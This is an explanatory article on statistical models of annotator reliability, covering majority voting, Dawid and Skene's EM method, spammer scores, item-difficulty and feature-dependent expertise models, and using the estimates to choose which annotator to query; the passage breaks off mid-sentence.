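# Estimating how reliable each annotator is, and using the estimates to choose whom to ask

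## What is being estimated, and why it matters whom you ask

Data annotation means labeling raw material, such as marking an email as a complaint or a scan as healthy. Machine-learning systems train on these labels, and researchers score the finished systems against them. Many of the labels come from people, some of whom make mistakes far more often than others. An annotator performance model is a statistical model that uses the labels a person has already given to estimate how likely that person is to get the next one right. Whoever runs the project can use these estimates to give some people's labels less weight or to decide whom to ask next.

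Labelling mistakes are common even in datasets that researchers rely on. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, collected published estimates of the share of wrong labels. The estimate is 5.8% for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and 23.9% for TACRED, which tests whether software can extract relations between people and organisations from text. For GoEmotions, a set of online comments with emotion labels, it may be as high as 30%.

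Suppose a firm has 10,000 customer emails and four people, called annotators, who can mark each one as a complaint or not. A query is one question to one annotator about whether an email is a complaint. The true label is the answer the firm would count as correct, which nobody yet knows for most of the emails. An annotator's reliability is the probability that he or she gives the true label. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) compared about 60 methods for choosing what to label in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* and found no settled definition of "annotator performance". Some researchers use it to mean accuracy, others confidence or uncertainty. The survey uses the probability of a correct label in its own formulas.

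### One good annotator or several ordinary ones

An obvious way to reduce mistakes is to ask several people and go with the majority. Suppose three annotators are each right 70% of the time and err independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The two extra labels add 8.4 percentage points. A single annotator who is right 90% of the time does better than the three together, with a third of the labels. Seven annotators at 70% reach 87.4%, and it takes nine to get past 90%.

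Annotators in real groups differ in reliability, so the choice is often between the whole group and its best member. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) analyzes three annotators with reliabilities p − d, p and p + d. Their majority vote is right with probability 3p² − 2p³ + (2p − 1)d². If the middle annotator is right 70% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the best annotator only when the best leads the middle one by less than about nine percentage points.

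Weighting the votes removes the harm, but the extra labels still aren't very useful. Suppose complaints and non-complaints are equally common, and a 90% annotator says "complaint" while two 70% annotators say the opposite. The first label gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "complaint", and the other two together give odds of about 5.4 to 1 against. The best guess still follows the 90% annotator, so the two further labels can change the firm's confidence but never its answer. All these calculations also overstate the group's accuracy, because they assume that annotators make errors independently. If everyone misreads the same vague guideline, adding votes won't correct the mistake.

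The choice of annotator also depends on price, since good annotators may cost more. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) set the price of a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10, then tested how to divide a budget between them when fine-tuning language models on five binary classification tasks. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because so few good ones were affordable. A mixture was best from $256 to $1,024, and only good labels above that. The prices were arbitrary, and different prices would change these thresholds.

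### What reliability can depend on

This only helps a firm that knows which of its four people is the one at 90%. Otherwise the firm has to estimate each person's reliability, and it must first decide how complicated a measure of reliability to use.

Herde and colleagues list several influences on how well someone labels, including knowledge of the subject, the difficulty of the question, motivation, pay, concentration, the ability to learn and collaboration between annotators. Some of these have measurable effects; for example, in one crowdsourcing study they cite, raising pay from $0.10 to $0.25 per query improved the labels. But they judge it infeasible to model each influence separately. A typical project lacks the data to do so, because it records who gave which label to which item but not how motivated or attentive each annotator was. So the models combine all the causes into one probability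 and specify only what that probability may vary with. The survey sorts these models into three types, using the reading of handwritten digits as its example.

| Type of reliability | What it varies with | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the annotator only | 90% right on every digit |
| Class-dependent | the annotator and the true class of the item | 90% right on 1s, 70% right on 7s |
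| Query-dependent | the annotator, the true class and the particular item | unlikely to be right on one badly written 7 that looks like a 2 |

The survey calls the class-dependent type "annotation-dependent" because it also covers queries whose right answer is not a class. Each type can be persistent, meaning constant for the whole project, or time-varying, which allows for people who improve with practice or slip as they tire. Of the twenty or so models the survey tabulates, only two let reliability change over time.

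Query-dependent reliability is the most realistic of the three and the hardest to estimate. Suppose an annotator has labelled 100 digits, ten of each kind, and somebody has checked the answers. A uniform estimate near 90% then has a standard error of 3 points. An estimate for the 7s alone uses only ten labels, so if the true figure is 70%, its standard error is more than 14 points. For a single item there is usually no record, because the annotator has not seen it before, so the model has to use the record on similar items.

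Class-dependent reliability raises a puzzle of its own. The annotator's record gives one figure for 1s and another for 7s, but the whole point of the query is that nobody knows whether this digit is a 1 or a 7. The usual answer is to average over the possibilities:

P(correct on this item) = Σ over classes of P(item belongs to class) × P(correct, given class)

If the digit is a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, the annotator in the table has a predicted reliability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. The class probabilities normally come from the classifier the project is training, so the classifier's errors carry over into the prediction.

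This average can change whom to ask. If a second annotator is right 80% of the time on both digits, the first annotator is the better choice for the item above, at 82% against 80%. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the digit is more likely a 7, the first annotator drops to 78% and the second is the better choice. Herde and colleagues describe one method that doesn't average and instead scores each annotator by their accuracy on their best class. This method gives the first annotator 90% for every item, including the obvious 7s, and Herde and colleagues consider this a flaw.

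### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct evidence of an annotator's reliability comes from gold questions, which are queries with known answers mixed in among the ordinary ones. Experts usually supply the answers beforehand. Klie and colleagues describe projects that use the results to retrain people who miss too many, send batches back, drop annotators, or give the strong ones harder work such as checking others. But every gold question takes an annotator's time on an item that needed no label. With only 20 gold questions, an accuracy estimate near 90% has a standard error of almost 7 points, too large to tell a 90% annotator from an 85% one.

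Estimating reliability from agreement between annotators requires no gold questions, only items that more than one person has labelled. The simplest version scores each annotator by how often they match the majority. The classic refinement is Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which uses expectation-maximization to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Few dataset builders seem to use it. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They found only three datasets whose makers reported combining labels with a probabilistic model of any kind; majority voting was the norm.

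Raw agreement can be misleading. Two people who each mark 90% of emails "not a complaint" at random, without reading them, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, defined as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), corrects for this and gives these two a score of zero. But even corrected agreement doesn't measure correctness, because people who share a misunderstanding agree very well. And on subjective questions, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, careful people may disagree without anyone being at fault.

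Another option is to ask annotators how sure they are, or to let them answer "uncertain". Herde and colleagues cite studies in which people judged their own performance reliably in some domains. They also cite the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people not to notice their own errors, which a large crowdsourcing study confirmed. If the effect holds for a given task, self-reports are least trustworthy for the annotators a project most needs to identify.

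The last kind of evidence is how consistent annotators are with themselves. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the standard test, in which annotators see some of the same items again after a delay. This takes time and money, and the longer sessions can make annotators tired and careless. The test also measures stability rather than accuracy, since someone who misreads the guideline the same way every time gets a perfect score. Inconsistency is more informative, because when a person gives two different answers to the same item, at least one is wrong. If an annotator changes their answer on 30% of repeated items, at most 85% of the labels they gave those items can be right.

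Projects often combine these sources, which can give different results. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated on a five-point scale how similar two language-model responses were. The researchers included pairs of identical responses as catch items, and repeated some ordinary pairs later with the order reversed. Individual annotators were fairly consistent, with every repeat rating within one point of the original. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.329 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles rating scales and missing labels (1 is perfect).

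*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of evidence in a single score, a weighted average of an annotator's self-consistency and average agreement with the others. It recomputes the scores until they settle, rescaling them each time so that the mean is 1. In a project on Chinese news, the team replaced one low-scoring annotator with a high-scoring one, and average agreement rose from 0.396 to 0.465. But the score is partly based on agreement, and removing the person who agrees least tends to raise the average whether or not that person was wrong, so the rise is weaker evidence than it looks. A second case is more persuasive, in which using the scores to build and weight training labels raised a classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.691 to 0.740.

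### Choosing the item and choosing the person

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which items to have labelled instead of taking them at random. It trains a classifier on the labels so far, scores the remaining items by how much a label would help, requests a label for the highest-scoring item, and retrains. A common score is the classifier's uncertainty, so an email it rates 50% likely to be a complaint is more useful to label than one it rates 99% likely. Traditional active learning assumes a single annotator who is always available and never wrong. With several fallible annotators, the algorithm also has to choose whom to ask.

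It can choose in sequence, picking the most useful item and then the annotator with the highest estimated reliability on it. Or it can choose the two jointly, for example by picking the pair with the largest product of item usefulness and annotator reliability. Suppose email A has a usefulness of 1.0 and its best available annotator is 55% reliable on it, while email B has a usefulness of 0.8 and an available annotator who is 90% reliable on it. The sequential rule selects A, and the answer is barely more reliable than a coin toss. The joint rule selects B, because its product is 0.72 and A's is 0.55.

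However, the joint rule needs more reliability estimates, and they must be more accurate. With 10,000 emails and four annotators, it needs 40,000 estimates per round, while the sequential rule needs four. The sequential rule also works as long as the estimates rank the annotators correctly, whereas the joint rule depends on their actual values. As Herde and colleagues point out, bad estimates then harm the choice of item as well as the choice of annotator.

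Either rule can get stuck if it always picks the person with the best estimate. An annotator who makes two early mistakes may never get another query, so the low estimate of their reliability is never corrected. This is the trade-off between exploration (asking people in order to learn about them) and exploitation (asking whoever looks best now). A simple fix is to send a small fraction of queries to a random annotator. It may be better to track how uncertain each estimate is. Nine right out of ten and 90 right out of 100 give the same point estimate, 0.9, but a probability distribution over the annotator's reliability is much wider in the first case.

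### A second label or a new item

So far, each query has been for an unlabelled item. The firm could also request another label for an email that already has one, which researchers call repeated labelling. Ipeirotis and colleagues, extending a 2008 conference paper led by Victor Sheng, studied when this helps. They took eight benchmark datasets, hid the true labels, generated artificial ones that were correct with a chosen probability, and trained decision trees on the relabelled data.

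Whether it was better to relabel old items or label new ones depended on how noisy the labels were and how much data there already was. On a mushroom dataset with 100 items and labels that were 60% reliable, relabelling the same items improved the classifier more than adding new ones. With 50 items and 80% reliability, adding new items helped more. Relabelling soon made the 50 labels nearly perfect, and after that 50 items were too few to learn from.

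Repeated labelling compares better with single labelling when the items themselves cost money, for example when somebody has to take each photograph. If an item costs three times as much as a label, an item with five labels costs 8 units and an item with one label costs 4. The same budget then buys half as many items, but if each label is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. In that setting, the majority vote beat single labels on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other.

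Choosing the items with the most disagreement is a poor way to decide which ones should get extra labels. If annotators are 60% reliable, a split of 600 votes to 400 is what we would expect for an item whose label is already settled. Three matching labels from equally reliable annotators would still be wrong 23% of the time, assuming both classes are equally common. Ipeirotis and colleagues got better results with a measure of uncertainty that takes the number of votes into account.

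Their simulations did not estimate each annotator's reliability, which affects the conclusion. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, trained a classifier on single labels and then scored each annotator by how often their labels matched its predictions. They proved that, in a simple two-class case with free items and a large enough fixed budget, one label per item is best once annotators are at least 82.5% reliable. In their image experiments, one label per item was best even at much lower reliability, including when only about one in five simulated workers was always right and the rest guessed. Under ordinary expectation-maximization, extra labels on the same images still helped. It seems that second labels are useful partly because they expose unreliable annotators, and that a project with another way of finding those annotators needs fewer second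 labels.

Recent results on human labels also mostly favour spreading the budget over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each additional vote on an item improved predictions in three collections of emotion labels. On IEMOCAP, one of these collections, the first additional vote cut the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a logarithmic unit) and the next by 0.221. In all 15 budget settings tested, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. A project can also make this choice item by item. *ActiveLab* (2023) scores labelled and unlabelled items on the same scale and selects those with the highest scores. A labelled item tends to score highest when its annotators disagree, or when the classifier confidently contradicts its current label.

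## Working out who is reliable without an answer key: Dawid and Skene's method

Asking several people about the same item exposes unreliable annotators only if the project can tell from their disagreements who was wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They studied patient records in which several doctors had made entries and nobody knew the correct ones. Their method estimates the correct entries and each doctor's error rates together.

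Dawid and Skene's best-known data are still used as a test case. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020), five anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and used a four-point scale to rate each patient's health before an operation. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated each form once, giving seven ratings per patient and 315 in all.

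If a hospital instead treated its most senior doctor as always right and marked the others against that doctor, it would miss the senior's errors and could misjudge how often the others are wrong. Suppose the senior and a junior doctor are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently. They would agree on only 82% of patients (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so the junior would appear to be wrong 18% of the time instead of 10%.

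### How agreement reveals reliability

In the simplest case, with two classes and a single reliability for each annotator, ordinary algebra is enough. Two annotators with reliabilities q₁ and q₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent:

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

Suppose A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 70% of the time. A then agrees with each of the others on 66% of items, and B and C agree with each other on 58%. The left-hand side of the formula is 0.32 for each pair that includes A and 0.16 for B and C.

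These three agreement rates are enough to recover the reliabilities. Multiplying A's two figures and dividing by the third gives (2q_A − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so 2q_A − 1 = 0.8 and A is 90% reliable. This needs at least three annotators, because two would give only one agreement rate for two unknowns.

### The model and its two updates

Dawid and Skene's model allows any number of classes, and an annotator's error rates can differ between them. It contains two kinds of unknown number:

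- π_k is the frequency of class k among the items.
- θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j reports class l when the true class is k. Together these probabilities make up annotator j's confusion matrix.

The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. If y_ij is the label that annotator j gave item i, the probability of all the labels on that item is

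Σ over k of π_k × Π over j of θ_j(k, y_ij)

The likelihood is the product of this expression over all items. The method searches for the frequencies and matrices that maximize it. For the anaesthetists, that means fitting 63 free numbers to 315 ratings, with twelve numbers for each doctor's matrix and three for the class frequencies.

We could easily count each annotator's errors if we knew the true classes, or work out the probable classes if we knew the error rates. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations. Let T_i(k) be the current probability that item i belongs to class k.

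1. **Update the annotators.** θ_j(k, l) becomes the sum of T_i(k) over the items that j labelled l, divided by the sum of T_i(k) over all the items that j labelled. π_k becomes the average of T_i(k) over all items.
2. **Update the items.** T_i(k) becomes π_k × Π over j of θ_j(k, y_ij), divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes.

The usual starting guess is the share of votes for each class. No round can lower the likelihood, and the algorithm stops when the estimates barely change from one round to the next. Annotators don't have to label every item, because the sums and products can skip missing labels.

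### One round by hand

Suppose three annotators have each marked five emails as a complaint (C) or not (N). The last two columns give the probability that each email is a complaint, before and after one round.

| Email | A | B | C | Starting guess (share of votes) | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | C | C | N | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | N | N | N | 0.00 | 0.04 |
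| 4 | N | N | C | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | C | N | N | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The starting guesses add up to 2.33 expected complaints and 2.67 expected non-complaints. Annotator A marked emails 1, 2 and 5 as complaints, and these account for 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 2 of the 2.33. A's estimated sensitivity, the probability of recognising a complaint, is therefore 2 / 2.33 = 0.86. A marked emails 3 and 4 as non-complaints, so A's estimated specificity, the probability of recognising a non-complaint, is 1.67 / 2.67 = 0.63. The same calculations give B a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.88, and C a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.75. The estimated share of complaints is 2.33 / 5 = 0.47.

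The second step applies these figures to each email. For email 4, which only annotator C marked as a complaint:

- If it is a complaint: 0.47 × 0.14 × 0.29 × 0.57 = 0.011
- If it isn't: 0.53 × 0.63 × 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.073

The new probability is 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.073) = 0.13. Emails 4 and 5 each received one vote in three for "complaint", but email 5 is now twice as likely as email 4 to be a complaint, because its single vote came from A, who seems better at recognising complaints.

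Further rounds push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. Email 5's probability takes about twenty rounds to drop below 1%, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of EM as "slow but sure". B's estimated sensitivity and specificity both end at 100%, based on only five labels.

### How one annotator can outvote two

A project can use the estimated error rates to weight the votes. In the earlier example, one annotator at 90% outweighed two at 70%, and the margin is wider against two at 60%. If the classes are equally common, the 90% annotator's label gives odds of 9 to 1 in its favor, and each opposing label multiplies those odds by 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3. The odds are then 9 × (2/3)² = 4, so the 90% annotator's answer is right with probability 0.8. Six annotators at 60% would have to disagree with that answer to overrule it.

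When each annotator has a separate sensitivity and specificity, changing one annotator's label from negative to positive shifts the log-odds that the item is positive by logit(sensitivity) + logit(specificity), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). This sum is the annotator's weight in the vote, and it is zero for someone who guesses at random.

The matrices can also show which annotator suits which item. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the judgements of five dentists who checked X-rays for tooth decay. They estimated that one dentist recognised 91% of decayed teeth but only 69% of healthy ones, while the other four recognised at least 90% of healthy teeth and between 41% and 71% of decayed ones. So the first dentist is the best of the five to ask about a tooth that is very likely decayed, and the worst for one that is almost certainly healthy.

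### Using the items to judge the annotators

Dawid and Skene's method uses only the labels and ignores the emails' text, which is also evidence. For example, if email 5 contains the words "I want my money back", A was probably right about it.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Supervised Learning from Multiple Experts*, added this evidence by training a classifier inside the EM loop. They worked on software that detects cancer in medical images. A biopsy can usually settle the diagnosis, but it is expensive and invasive, so developers often train on radiologists' opinions. Their two-class model gives each radiologist a sensitivity and a specificity, and it uses the classifier's prediction for each image instead of one overall frequency of cancer.

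In each round, the algorithm combines the classifier's prediction with the radiologists' weighted votes to get a probability that each image is positive. It uses these probabilities to re-estimate each radiologist's reliability and also to retrain the classifier. An image with a probability of 0.8 counts as 80% of a positive example and 20% of a negative one.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to several classes, ordered scales and measurements. It also reported the fullest tests, the main one using 2,115 mammogram regions with biopsy results and five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random cancer above a random benign region. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The method's classifier reached 0.913, compared with 0.882 after training on majority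 votes and 0.915 after training on the biopsy results. The method's estimates of the true labels scored 0.991, compared with 0.962 for majority voting. With one good radiologist and seven poor ones, this gap widened, with scores of 0.967 and 0.872.

Training the classifier inside the loop also beat estimating the labels first and training afterwards, by 0.972 to 0.921 for the labels and 0.905 to 0.884 for the classifier. But the test was as favourable to the method as possible, because these simulated radiologists erred exactly as the model assumes, independently of one another and at the same rate on every image in a class.

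The evidence from real annotators is more limited. In one test, four radiologists assessed 75 breast lesions on MRI scans. The classifier scored 0.879 with the joint method and 0.828 with majority voting, but the recovered labels were only slightly better, at 0.944 against 0.937. In a larger test, 164 online workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, with ten workers judging each of 800 pairs. A simpler version of the joint method, which ignores item features and closely resembles Dawid and Skene's method, recovered the right answers more often than majority voting did.

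### Telling a spammer from someone who is consistently wrong

An accuracy figure can rank annotators in the wrong order. Suppose 10% of emails are complaints, and one annotator marks every email "not a complaint" without reading it. That annotator is right 90% of the time, while a careful colleague with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% is right 80% of the time. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, proposed a score that avoids this problem:

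Score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

They define a spammer as an annotator whose labels don't depend on the true class, whether the annotator is lazy, confused or a bot. A spammer's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, which gives a score of zero. A perfect annotator scores 1.

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy if 10% are complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not a complaint" | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0 |
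| Careful but fallible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.36 |
| Has the two labels the wrong way round | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.64 |

Squaring explains the high score in the last row. Someone who gives the wrong label 90% of the time is as informative as someone who gives the right one 90% of the time, provided whoever combines the labels knows to reverse the wrong ones. EM reverses them automatically by giving such an annotator a negative weight in the vote. With more than two classes, the score measures how much the rows of the confusion matrix differ from one another, since a spammer's rows are all the same.

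The score doesn't account for some mistakes being more serious than others. A hospital may care far more about a missed cancer than a false alarm, but the formula treats sensitivity and specificity alike. Raykar and Yu acknowledge that an earlier score by Ipeirotis and colleagues can directly include how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Where the estimates go wrong

The method can reverse its estimates for all the annotators at once. Suppose the two classes are swapped, so that every complaint becomes a non-complaint. Each annotator's sensitivity becomes 1 minus their old specificity, and their specificity becomes 1 minus their old sensitivity. The two terms in the likelihood change places, so their sum stays the same. The labels therefore fit accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70% for A, B and C exactly as well as accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30%. On a four-point scale there are 24 equivalent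 solutions, one for each ordering of the classes.

Starting from the vote shares normally leads to the sensible solution. Pullin and colleagues also use a prior (an assumption made before seeing any data) that annotators are right about 60% of the time. Both remedies assume that most annotators are better than chance, so they steer the method towards the wrong answer if a badly worded guideline leads most annotators to use the labels backwards.

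EM can also stop at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one may exist elsewhere. Raykar and colleagues recommend several restarts from different guesses, after which a project can keep the solution with the highest likelihood. But restarts can't settle a tie, and the five emails produce one. Starting from the vote shares, the algorithm ended with B perfect and email 5 a non-complaint. If it starts from probabilities that lean 90% towards A's labels, it ends with A perfect and email 5 a complaint. The two solutions have exactly the same likelihood, so the project would need more labels to choose between them.

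Annotators with few labels tend to get extreme estimates, as B did. In the anaesthetists' data, only one of the 45 patients seems to belong in the fourth category, so the reliability estimates for that category depend heavily on the fitting method. Pullin and colleagues estimated that all five anaesthetists were 96% or 97% reliable there when they used the single best-fitting set of values, but only 63% to 69% reliable when they averaged over all plausible values. Averaging also lowered the probability that one patient belonged in the second category from 98% to 62%.

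Averaging gives more realistic estimates of uncertainty, but it doesn't make up for missing data. The prior in that analysis is equivalent to roughly eight imaginary ratings per category, 60% of them correct. Only one patient is in the fourth category, so the estimates for that category mostly reflect the prior.

Crowdsourcing workers normally label only a few items each. In one dataset that Raykar and Yu used, 76 people judged the order of events in a text, and half of them labelled 16 items or fewer. Raykar and Yu recomputed each annotator's score on 100 random resamples of the data and ranked people by the lower end of a 95% interval. This keeps a newcomer from ranking at the top after a few lucky labels. But it also discourages trying new annotators, since even a good newcomer starts with a wide interval and so a low rank. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) also calculated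 confidence intervals, in their case for workers' error rates, and used them to remove poor workers.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

The method's most serious weakness is its assumption that annotators err independently. Raykar and colleagues admit in a footnote that this does not always hold, because almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their labels agree more on some images than the model predicts. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) partly addresses this by giving each item its own difficulty. That accounts for agreement on easy items, but not for agreement caused by a shared misunderstanding.

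In the earlier example, A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. Suppose B and C had the same trainer and picked up some of the same bad habits, so that they are both wrong on 20% of items, instead of the 9% expected if their errors were independent, and agree on 80% instead of 58%. Everyone's accuracy is unchanged, and A still agrees with each of them 66% of the time, but the formula for agreement now gives very different estimates of accuracy.

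| Annotator | True reliability | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 71% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 89% |

Anyone who trusted these estimates would send the next queries to B or C and might dismiss A. A little shared error is enough to cause this. If B and C agreed on 66% of items, all three would look equally reliable, and if they agreed on more, A would look the least reliable. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

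The anaesthetists' data may have a similar problem. The model treats one doctor's three ratings of each form as independent, although someone who misreads a form once may misread it the same way a few weeks later. In Pullin and colleagues' averaged estimates, this doctor is the most reliable of the five in three of the four categories. The doctor may really be more reliable, or may look so partly because the three ratings tend to agree with each other.

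The same arithmetic applies to a panel of language models that judge other models' answers. If two judges share a preference for longer answers, they will agree for a reason unrelated to quality. The method could then rate both as more reliable than a third judge without that preference.

With three annotators, a project can't detect the problem from the labels alone, because estimating three reliabilities uses all three agreement rates. Four annotators have six agreement rates, which leaves two for checking the model. If B and C agree with each other more often than their agreement with the other two predicts, the project can count them as closer to one vote than two. But this needs many items that all four have labelled, and it fails if all four share the misunderstanding. The labels may then fit the model perfectly, with the shared mistake as the "true" class.

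The more dependable remedy is a set of answers from outside the group, such as biopsy results or gold questions. If A and B each answered 50 gold questions, the difference between their measured accuracies would have a standard error of about 8 points, small enough to detect a true gap of 20. But whoever writes the answers must not share the annotators' misunderstanding. If B's trainer writes them, B will still score higher than A.

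## Annotators who are good at some items and bad at others

A confusion matrix gives an annotator the same error rates on every item in a class. If a radiologist reads sharp scans well and blurry ones badly, the matrix contains only error rates averaged over both kinds of scan. Those averages are a poor guide to whether this radiologist or a colleague should read the next scan, which will be either sharp or blurry.

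### One skill per person, one difficulty per item

A simple way to let reliability vary between items is to give each item a difficulty. The idea comes from educational testing, where Georg Rasch published a model of test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty in 1960. Whitehill and colleagues applied a similar model to annotators in 2009, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) continues this line of work. In Whitehill's version,

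P(correct) = sigmoid(skill / difficulty), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 1 and 62% of the time on an item of difficulty 4. EM can estimate the skills, difficulties and true labels together. The main benefit is that the skill estimates are fairer to annotators who happened to get the hard items and would otherwise look careless.

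Zhao and colleagues used a model of this kind in active learning. According to the survey by Herde and colleagues, the method first picks the most useful item. It then leaves room for exploration by either drawing an annotator with probability proportional to estimated reliability, or usually taking the best annotator and occasionally a random one.

But difficulty never changes who is the best person to ask. An annotator with a skill of 2 beats one with a skill of 1 on every item, and only the size of the lead varies. The lead is 2 percentage points at difficulty 0.25, 15 points at difficulty 1 and 6 points at difficulty 4. A project could therefore save an expensive annotator for items of middling difficulty. But the formula can't represent an email that is hard for one person and easy for another. It also makes everyone with positive skill right more than half the time, so it can't represent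 a polite complaint that most people misread.

### Reliability as a function of the item's features

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let each annotator's reliability depend on the item's features, the numbers that describe it to the classifier. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, gave a fuller account with more tests. For two classes, the model has two parts:

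- The classifier: P(item x is positive) = sigmoid(α·x + β)
- Annotator t's reliability: η_t(x) = sigmoid(w_t·x + γ_t)

Here w_t·x is a weighted sum of the item's features. A positive weight on a feature means that annotator t does better on items with more of it, and γ_t sets how well the annotator does in general.

Suppose the firm's emails have one feature, x, which is 1 for emails about billing and −1 for emails about delivery. Annotator A used to work in billing and annotator B in delivery.

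| Annotator | w | γ | Billing emails | Delivery emails | Average, if half are of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.2 | 90% | 55% | 72.5% |
| B | −1 | 1.2 | 55% | 90% | 72.5% |

A single reliability figure would make these two people look interchangeable. Sending each email to the person who is better at that kind gives labels that are 90% reliable instead of 72.5%, at no extra cost.

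The same numbers weight the votes. The log-odds that an email is a complaint are the classifier's log-odds, α·x + β, plus w_t·x + γ_t for each annotator t who said "complaint" and minus w_t·x + γ_t for each annotator t who said the opposite. Suppose the classifier gives even odds, A says "complaint" and B disagrees. On a billing email the log-odds are 2.2 − 0.2 = 2, so the email is a complaint with probability 0.88. On a delivery email the same two votes give a probability of 0.12.

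Training uses the same EM loop as Raykar and colleagues' joint method, except that it updates the annotator estimates differently. Their method counts each annotator's probable errors, but a single count isn't enough here because an annotator's accuracy depends on the item's features. So the algorithm fits a logistic regression for each annotator, which predicts from those features whether the annotator's label matches the probable true label. No formula gives the best weights directly, so a numerical optimizer searches for them.

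The tradeoff is that the model has no separate sensitivity and specificity, so it can't represent an annotator who says "complaint" too readily, except where the features reveal the class.

### How strong the evidence for varying expertise is

Yan and colleagues tested the model partly on simulated annotators. They divided each of four public datasets into five clusters of similar items and created five annotators. Each annotator was always right in one cluster and wrong 35% of the time in the other four. Trained without any true labels, the model's classifier reached an AUC between 0.83 and 0.93. On three of the datasets, this was within about 0.02 of its AUC when trained on all the true labels. On the fourth, which had only 214 items, its AUC was 0.83 without the true labels and 0.92 with them.

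These tests show that the method can find specialists when they exist, but not that real annotators specialise. They also put simpler models at a disadvantage. If the clusters are of similar size, every simulated annotator is right about 72% of the time overall, so a model with one reliability figure per annotator can barely tell them apart. On one dataset, such a model rated all five annotators almost equally reliable and did worse than a classifier trained on one annotator's labels.

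The tests on real annotators are less clear. In one, five cardiologists judged heart-wall motion in ultrasound recordings of 220 cases. The model selected one cardiologist's label for each case, and a classifier trained on the selected labels clearly beat one trained on the labels of a randomly chosen cardiologist. But always using the best cardiologist's labels might also have beaten random choice. There was also no independent diagnosis, so Yan and colleagues treated the majority vote of the same five cardiologists as the truth, which favours those who tend to agree with the others.

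A second experiment on these recordings is closer to a direct comparison. When all the cardiologists' labels were available, a model with item-dependent reliability did about as well as one with a fixed reliability for each cardiologist. The item-dependent model did better on two other collections, one of medical-record passages and one of film ratings. However, it also learned from unlabelled items, which the simpler model could not do, so its advantage may have had little to do with expertise.

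Only the breast-cancer test had both real annotators and biopsy results. Three radiologists had labelled 75 cases, and the models trained on 40% of them. The item-dependent models beat majority voting and every radiologist, and one reached an AUC of 0.82. But with eight features, the model had to estimate nine numbers per radiologist from about 30 labels each. Yan and colleagues concluded in 2010 that expertise varies from item to item in real tasks. That is plausible, but their results are much stronger evidence for modelling annotators than for modelling them item by item.

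### Choosing the item and the annotator together

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2011), in *Active Learning from Crowds*, used the model to decide what to ask and whom. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit the classifier and the annotators' weights to the labels so far.
2. Calculate the features of an ideal item, one that the classifier is unsure about and on which at least one annotator is reliable.
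3. Find the real unlabelled item whose features are closest to the ideal.
4. Ask the annotator with the highest estimated reliability on that real item.
5. Add the label and start again.

In the notation above, the second step looks for the item and annotator with the lowest value of

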